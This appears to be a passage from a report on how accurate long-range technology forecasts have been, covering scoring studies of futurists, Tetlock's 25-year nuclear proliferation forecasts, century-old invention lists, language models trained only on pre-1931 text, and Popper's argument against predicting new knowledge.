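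Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and ignored the fiction. They marked each prediction as right, as wrong, or as either ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend suggested. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

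On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the record "fine". Asimov impressed him most, because many of Asimov's correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious in 1964. Heinlein's correct predictions were often trivial, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. Karnofsky argued that if writers guessing casually could do this well, people who spent thousands of hours on AI forecasts were worth listening to.

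The software engineer Dan Luu published much harsher scores later that year. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them for their successes or failures, and graded their predictions as written. Several had made too few clear predictions to score. Patrick Dixon got 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

An admirer of Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as nearly correct. Luu checked the Wikipedia list the admirer cited and found that 4 of 59 predictions were correct, or 7 of 62 with some doubtful ones included. Most of the correct predictions were safe, such as wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. The boldest predictions failed, including one from 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year.

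Luu had three main objections to Karnofsky's reading of such records:

- **Near misses.** Karnofsky left them out of the calculation, but Luu counts a near miss as a miss. With 50 right, 50 wrong and 30 near misses (invented numbers), the first method gives 50% and the second gives 38%.
- **Vague predictions.** Arb had marked some statements as clearly right that Luu would not have scored at all. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another said only that something "may well" happen.
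- **Kurzweil's scores.** Karnofsky relied on an earlier project in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions, and cited 12% as true. That was the share of all individual ratings that said "true", although volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 came closest to "true".

Luu is right that these choices all raise the score. But he also accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the futurists on his own list under stricter grading, so part of the disagreement comes from grading different people. His method also has weaknesses, since he graded alone and chose the more successful forecasters he used for comparison from memory, which he admits could introduce bias.

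Strict marking can also count a forecast as wrong when only its date was wrong. Kurzweil expected telephones that translated between languages by the early 2000s. Luu marked this as wrong and said in 2022 that such translation still worked poorly. Phones can now translate live conversations reasonably well, so the forecast was about 20 years too early. *Futurism’s Track Record*, an informal survey of past predictions, gives the impression that futurists in general judge what is feasible much better than when it will arrive. Similarly, in Fye and colleagues' data, experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. For an extinction-level capability, experts would therefore be more useful for estimating the possibility date than the date of the first build.

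Luu's deeper objection was to Karnofsky's claim that modern forecasters do better because they use probabilities and detailed models. One model Karnofsky cited gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing stopped getting cheaper and 88% if it became free. The result depended heavily on future hardware prices, and Luu thought someone without deep expertise had more or less guessed them. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. That supports Karnofsky's decision to take the forecasts seriously, but it does not show that the guess about hardware was good.

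### Why these records teach so little

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser reported that he had learned little from past forecasts about how much the organization should trust its own, and gave seven reasons. He also warned against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, which he had commissioned.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. RAND's 1964 panel expected "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses. That could mean one vaccine against everything, which still doesn't exist, or vaccines against particular diseases, which existed before the panel met. Vagueness is a serious problem in Mullins's study, where 41% of the forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation, and in Albright's, where judges disagreed most about loosely worded items such as new techniques for keeping fit. Kott and Perconti removed the vaguest statements, but their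 judges still had to guess what some forecasters had meant.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but Mullins's team could not find an exact count for that year. The team verified only 435 of the 761 forecasts it had judged clear enough to assess, and 152 of the 435 succeeded. The success rate across all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. The larger 2012 extension of the Fye study has the same weakness, since its analysts verified 1,055 of 2,092 assessable forecasts, according to New Space Economy.

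Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so their forecasts cannot be given Brier scores or tested for calibration. Kott and Perconti made this worse by rewriting claims that a technology might be possible given enough progress as claims that it would exist. Arb's study has no probabilities either, because Karnofsky did not ask for an estimate of the writers' confidence. Albright's study is a partial exception, because Kahn and Wiener said they agreed with 90–95% of their list.

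All of these studies lack a convincing baseline. Nobody asked ordinary Army officers in 1995 what they expected by 2020, so we can't tell whether 0.76 is impressive. Mullins compared her forecasts with random guesses, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time, but she assumed that an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. Doubling that period would have halved the figure. Muehlhauser finds this kind of baseline unconvincing, both in her study and in the one by Fye and colleagues. The 2022 tournament on existential risk was better designed in this respect.

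Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody had arranged to check their answers. This is especially true of the thriller in Kott and Perconti's sample and the casual remarks that Arb collected from Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It is also true of *The Year 2000*, which was subtitled as a framework for speculation. Poor scores in these studies may therefore understate how accurate careful forecasters could be.

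None of the studies was an experiment, so they cannot show why some forecasts did better. This mainly weakens the claim by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins that quantitative methods are more accurate. In the Mullins study, forecasts from measured trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from experts 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA document. Without that document, trend forecasts would have succeeded about 37% of the time, hardly better than the average for all methods. Forecasters also use trends mainly for things that already have a measured trend, and these may be easier to predict by any method.

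Muehlhauser's last reason is that past forecasts may be too unlike the ones that matter now. He was thinking of Open Philanthropy's grants, but the problem is worse for forecasts of extinction-level capabilities. It affects every study here, especially Kott and Perconti's, which left out the most relevant weapons. Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts came closest to avoiding the other problems. Some of Tetlock's questions had horizons of 25 years, but they were mostly about governments, economies and borders rather than inventions.

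## Whether anything can be forecast a century or more ahead

Philip Tetlock collected 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and border changes, which are still the longest-range probability forecasts that researchers have scored. Some of the forecasters also made forecasts for 2097.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as specialists because they said they worked on nuclear proliferation. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%. Tetlock told them to answer zero for any risk below about 5%, and 65% of the answers were zero.

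The table gives the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated after the last deadlines passed in 2022. The "base rate" columns show the score for giving every country the true rate of change.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
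| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists scored an average of 0.034 on nuclear weapons over the three horizons, and everyone else scored 0.057. On borders, the nine specialists scored 0.097 and everyone else 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

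Specialists scored better than other forecasters on the 25-year nuclear forecasts for two reasons, which contributed about equally. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea each a 71% to 75% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, while other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. They also gave lower chances to the countries that did not become nuclear powers, averaging 9% against 13%. Their largest error was giving Iran a 52% chance.

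This is good but limited evidence that some people could forecast one subject 25 years ahead. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, although only three countries changed status. The atomic bomb was already 43 years old when Tetlock first asked for forecasts, so the specialists were predicting which countries would copy an existing technology, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

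### Why expertise helped with only one subject

Treisman (2024), one of three political scientists who wrote commentaries on the study, proposed in *What is predictable?* that experts have an advantage only when causes are moderately regular. If causes are very regular, everyone predicts well, and if they are very irregular, nobody does. A specialist can check the fairly short list of things needed to build a bomb, but borders move for too many different reasons for expertise to help.

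A longer horizon can even make a forecast easier. In other work, Treisman found that higher income is reliably associated with a move to democracy over 10 to 20 years, but not always over shorter periods. Wealth seems to have its effect when something disruptive happens, such as a change of leader. It may be impossible to predict the year of such an event, but a 20-year period will usually include one.

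Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suspected that the generalists had relied on a theory popular at the time, that states with nuclear-armed enemies eventually get their own bomb. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked this in their reply to the commentaries, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, using eight states that the theory picks out, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The generalists gave six of the eight a higher chance of getting the bomb than the specialists did, mostly by 4 to 8 percentage points. John F. Kennedy made a much larger error of the same kind in 1963, when he projected 25 or more nuclear states, compared with the nine that existed sixty years later.

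The reply also measured how well each group ranked the countries. Specialists gave a country that became a declared nuclear power a higher probability than one that did not about 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. For generalists, the figure fell from 93% to 89%. On border questions, it fell from about 86% to 75% for both groups. These figures are high partly because many of the questions were easy. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that expertise would have been worth almost nothing if every nuclear question had been as hard as the one about Iran.

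Poast raises a different problem in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, which is that a good theory seldom gives a plain yes or no. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to its violent past, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but "untested" seems a better word, as it was for Herman Kahn's doomsday machine. The longer the horizon, the more conditions a careful forecaster has to attach, and the less likely it is that they will all hold so that the forecast can be scored.

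### The question due in 2097

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. One bomb on a military target would count, so the answers don't directly measure the risk of extinction. The table also gives the constant hazard rate that would produce each average answer.

| Horizon | Specialists | Yearly hazard | Others | Yearly hazard |
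|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers come close to a steady hazard of about 0.5% a year. The others' answers imply more than twice that hazard at first, but give the same probability by 2097. Tetlock and his co-authors had hoped that the better short-range forecasters would give a different answer for 2097, which would have been a reason to prefer that answer. They didn't, so their short-range track record doesn't help us choose between forecasts for the century.

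No one used a nuclear weapon in combat in the first 25 years, so the specialists' lower estimates scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues warn that they posed easy questions "in a placid period of history". A quiet period improves the score of anyone who gave a low estimate, whether or not the estimate was right. The chance of 25 years without nuclear use was 88% if the true hazard was 0.5% a year, and still 60% if it was 2% a year. Those years therefore favour the lower hazard by only about three to two. In a later study of expert forecasts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) also question how much of the long peace was due to policy and how much to luck.

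A single nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. Tetlock and his co-authors therefore recommend a logarithmic score for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, the penalty is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave it. Someone who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 and someone who said 10% gets 2.3, whereas their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. This increases the penalty for dismissing a nuclear war, but it does not solve the problem of scoring extinction forecasts.

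They also fitted a curve to the error at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100:

Brier score at t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^−β)

Here α and β are constants chosen to fit the data. On this curve, specialists' nuclear forecasts would still beat a coin toss after a century, while border forecasts would be no better than one soon after 50 years. But a coin toss is very easy to beat when changes are rare. On the nuclear questions, predicting no change anywhere did much better at 25 years. The curve also rises towards 1 at very long horizons, although a forecaster who knows nothing can always answer 50% and score 0.25. The data cover only three horizons, the longest being 25 years, which is too few to show how accurate forecasts would be at 100 years.

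### Lists of inventions that ran a century or more

The 2097 question won't resolve for another 71 years, but some old technology forecasts can already be checked. In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve. In 1892 the French physiologist Charles Richet published *Dans cent ans* ("In a hundred years"), which relied heavily on population trends. John Elfreth Watkins consulted American scientists and scholars for his December 1900 *Ladies' Home Journal* article, "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years". The British politician Lord Birkenhead published *The World in 2030* in 1930. Arthur C. Clarke, one of the three science-fiction writers Arb Research scored, ended *Profiles of the Future* (1962) with a chart of inventions up to 2100.

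The items below show the range of results. They are too few, and too deliberately varied, to give a success rate.

| Forecast | Has it happened? | Was the date right? |
|---|---|---|
| Boyle: the art of flying | Yes, by balloon in 1783 | No date given |
| Boyle: a reliable way to find longitude | Yes, with sea clocks in the 1760s | No date given |
| Boyle: turning one metal into another | Yes, mercury into gold in 1941 | No date given |
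| Boyle: living like a fish by training alone | No | No date given |
| Richet: the United States and Russia the strongest powers in 1992 | Yes, for about 45 years | Just missed, as the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 |
| Watkins: wireless telephone calls around the world by 2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Watkins: 350 to 500 million Americans by 2000 | No, about 281 million | No |
| Watkins: no more flies or mosquitoes by 2000 | No | No |
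| Birkenhead: steaks grown without cattle by 2030 | Partly, with a burger in 2013 | Not yet due |
| Clarke: a Moon landing by about 1970 | Yes, in 1969 | Yes |
| Clarke: fusion power by about 1990 | No power station yet | No |
| Clarke: colonies on other planets by about 2000 | No | No |
| Clarke: a global library by about 2005 | Yes, roughly, with the web | Yes |
| Clarke: machines more intelligent than people by about 2080 | Not in every field | Not yet due |

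Boyle looks like the best forecaster here only because he gave no deadlines. His forecast of flight came true in 1783, so it would still have looked like a failure a year earlier. A forecast that something will one day be possible can be proved right at any time, but it can be proved wrong only by showing that nature forbids it. This probably explains part of the impression in *Futurism’s Track Record* that futurists judge feasibility better than timing. Clarke was aware of the difference and wrote that his book did not try to describe the future, only the boundaries within which possible futures must lie, although his chart did give dates.

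Readers can also score old forecasts generously by reading modern meanings into their wording. Boyle hoped for "the cure of wounds at a distance". He may have meant treating the weapon that had made the wound, which people in his day talked about as a cure but which does not work. A modern reader might instead count the 2001 operation in which surgeons in New York used a robot to operate on a patient in France.

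Watkins expected guns with a range of 25 miles or more to fire shells "destroying whole cities". This was close to a real weapon, the nuclear shell that the United States fired from a cannon in a 1953 test. But he named no explosive that could destroy a city, and nobody in 1900 knew of one. A reader at the time would have had no good reason to believe this forecast and reject the one about mosquitoes.

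### Three centuries of material to choose from

The longer the period, the more old writing there is to search for lucky hits. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift described an "Engine" with which the most ignorant person could write books on philosophy, law or mathematics. According to Open Culture's *300 Years Before ChatGPT, Jonathan Swift’s Gulliver’s Travels Imagined Machines Writing Books* (2026), few people remembered the Engine until large language models appeared. Other researchers at Swift's academy are extracting sunbeams from cucumbers, softening marble for pillows and building houses from the roof down. Swift was making fun of the Royal Society, of which Boyle had been a founding member, not forecasting technology. Quoting the Engine without the other projects makes his satire look like a 300-year forecast.

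Fiction is especially easy to search in this way. One commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* points out that pulp magazines published so much varied science fiction that almost any invention has a plausible match. Complete lists such as Watkins's are safer because a reader can score every prediction, though people probably still reprint his list mainly for its hits.

Copying also makes the forecasting record look stronger than it is. J. B. S. Haldane complained that Birkenhead had taken many ideas from Haldane's *Daedalus*. If a forecast both men made comes true, such as babies grown outside the womb, it should count as one success.

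### Models that have read only old text

A language model trained only on old text could avoid much of the selection problem. Researchers could ask it about every invention on a list, including those that were never made, and score all the answers, rather than rely on the predictions people happened to remember. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed testing both forecasting and invention this way.

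Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. They then measured how well it predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short *New York Times* descriptions of historical events. The descriptions were harder to predict for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off.

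A sentence about television is hard for such a model to predict partly because the vocabulary is new, and the model's output does not include a probability for the event, so this is not a measure of foresight. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar measure for ten models or versions of models, and text from after a model's cut-off was between 1.19 and 1.42 times as hard to predict as earlier text. A modern model with a cut-off in 2023 had a ratio of 1.42, the same as one version of talkie. Its later text can have come from at most about three years after the cut-off, so the ratio cannot be measuring how far ahead a model can forecast.

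Later knowledge also gets into the training data. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably because of modern introductions and misdated documents. Such leaks would make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Even so, The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes poor forecasts from talkie, in which a second world war is doubtful and 2026 is a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

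Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute for training one on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this does not reliably remove what the model knows about later events. Models trained on old text have a different weakness, which is that their forecasts might not be what a well-informed person of the time would have said. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Those trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave to the right answer, but commercial models were better at writing their own answers, and no model was fully persuasive.

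None of this work yet includes a Brier score for technology forecasts. Levine and colleagues also want to test whether a model can come up with inventions that postdate its training data, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theory of computation that Alan Turing published in 1936, but they report no results. A model that produced Turing's theory from the texts of 1930 would have discovered it rather than forecast it. Karl Popper thought that anyone who predicted new knowledge would likewise have already discovered it.

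### Popper's argument

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

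He concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that social scientists who look for one are wasting their time. Henry Adams's law of phases is the kind of theory he had in mind.

Few people would dispute the first premise, at least for weapons. For the second, suppose scientists in 2026 had a reliable method for working out the theories their successors will discover in 2100. Using it would give them those theories now, so the theories would no longer be discoveries of 2100. Popper held that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that the same is true of a whole society of scientists. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler version in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to say what a wheel is, and by doing so invents it.

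Nuclear weapons fit the argument well. When Richet's book came out in 1892, nobody knew about radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered four years later. The United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs 53 years after the book, well within its hundred-year horizon. Richet could not have predicted the bomb from the physics of his day, however carefully he studied it. Clarke later listed nuclear energy, X-rays and radio among inventions that nobody had expected. His list of expected inventions included flying machines and submarines, which resemble items on Boyle's list.

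But the second premise is too strong, because people can sometimes predict what a discovery will do without knowing what it is. Adams thought in 1862 that science might let humanity blow up the world, and he had no idea how. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey estimated when a machine would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, though none of them knew the solution. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could likewise have said that people would one day move heavy loads with much less effort. Popper's reasoning rules out only knowing the content of a discovery in advance. Forecasts that leave out the content tend to be vague, like Adams's, or badly timed, like the researchers'.

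Popper accepted that some social predictions were possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under given conditions. He limited his conclusion to events that new knowledge could influence. His argument therefore covers weapons that depend on discoveries nobody has made, but not whether today's nuclear arsenals could kill everyone, since that depends on weapons that already exist.

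### What physics can show in advance

Some technologies fall between those two cases because known physics allows them but nobody can build them yet. Eric Drexler, who described molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation*, calls the study of them exploratory engineering. Exploratory engineers ask only whether a device would work if someone could make it, not whether a factory could make it with today's tools at a reasonable price. They use parts whose behaviour established theory can predict, and they leave wide safety margins wherever a quantity is uncertain. The design need not be the best one, because any design that works on paper shows that at least that much is possible.

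Space travel is the standard example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. By modern figures, reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The full rocket must then be about 8.5 times as heavy as the empty one, so fuel and oxygen make up 88% of its mass at launch. Building such a rocket is difficult but plainly not impossible, and Tsiolkovsky could argue for it decades before anyone flew a liquid-fuelled rocket.

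The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. No one could have predicted that year from the rocket equation, which only relates speeds to masses. It doesn't account for how long engineers would take to develop pumps and guidance systems, or for governments paying for large rockets because they wanted missiles.

The wait between a sound argument that something is possible and the first working example varies widely. Nine years passed between Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the first reactor, and 54 between Tsiolkovsky's equation and the first satellite. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837, 104 years before the first working programmable computer ran in 1941. Drexler published detailed designs for molecular machinery in *Nanosystems* in 1992, and 34 years later nobody has built an assembler. The first three examples all succeeded,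 so the typical wait is probably longer than theirs. A forecaster can estimate the wait more precisely only when the remaining steps are known, as they were for the MAUD committee in 1941, and by then the technology is usually years or decades away rather than a century.

Calculations of this kind can also be wrong about what is possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work as described, because the tools for moving single atoms would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such tools. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council left the dispute unresolved, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems might eventually work.

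Claims that something is impossible are riskier still, since they assume that no undiscovered process could make a difference. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun's known energy sources could last. He concluded that people could not count on its light for "many million years longer" unless it had "sources now unknown to us". It did have one, nuclear fusion, which had not yet been discovered and will keep the Sun shining for about five billion more years. Any claim, based on present physics, that no weapon of the next century could kill everyone needs the same exception for unknown processes.

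A positive result is safer, because a new discovery seldom stops a sound design from working. But a sound design for a weapon would not establish that the weapon could cause extinction. Physics can be used to calculate the energy a bomb would release or how fast a machine could copy itself. Whether anyone would survive depends partly on defences not yet invented, and Popper's argument applies to those too.
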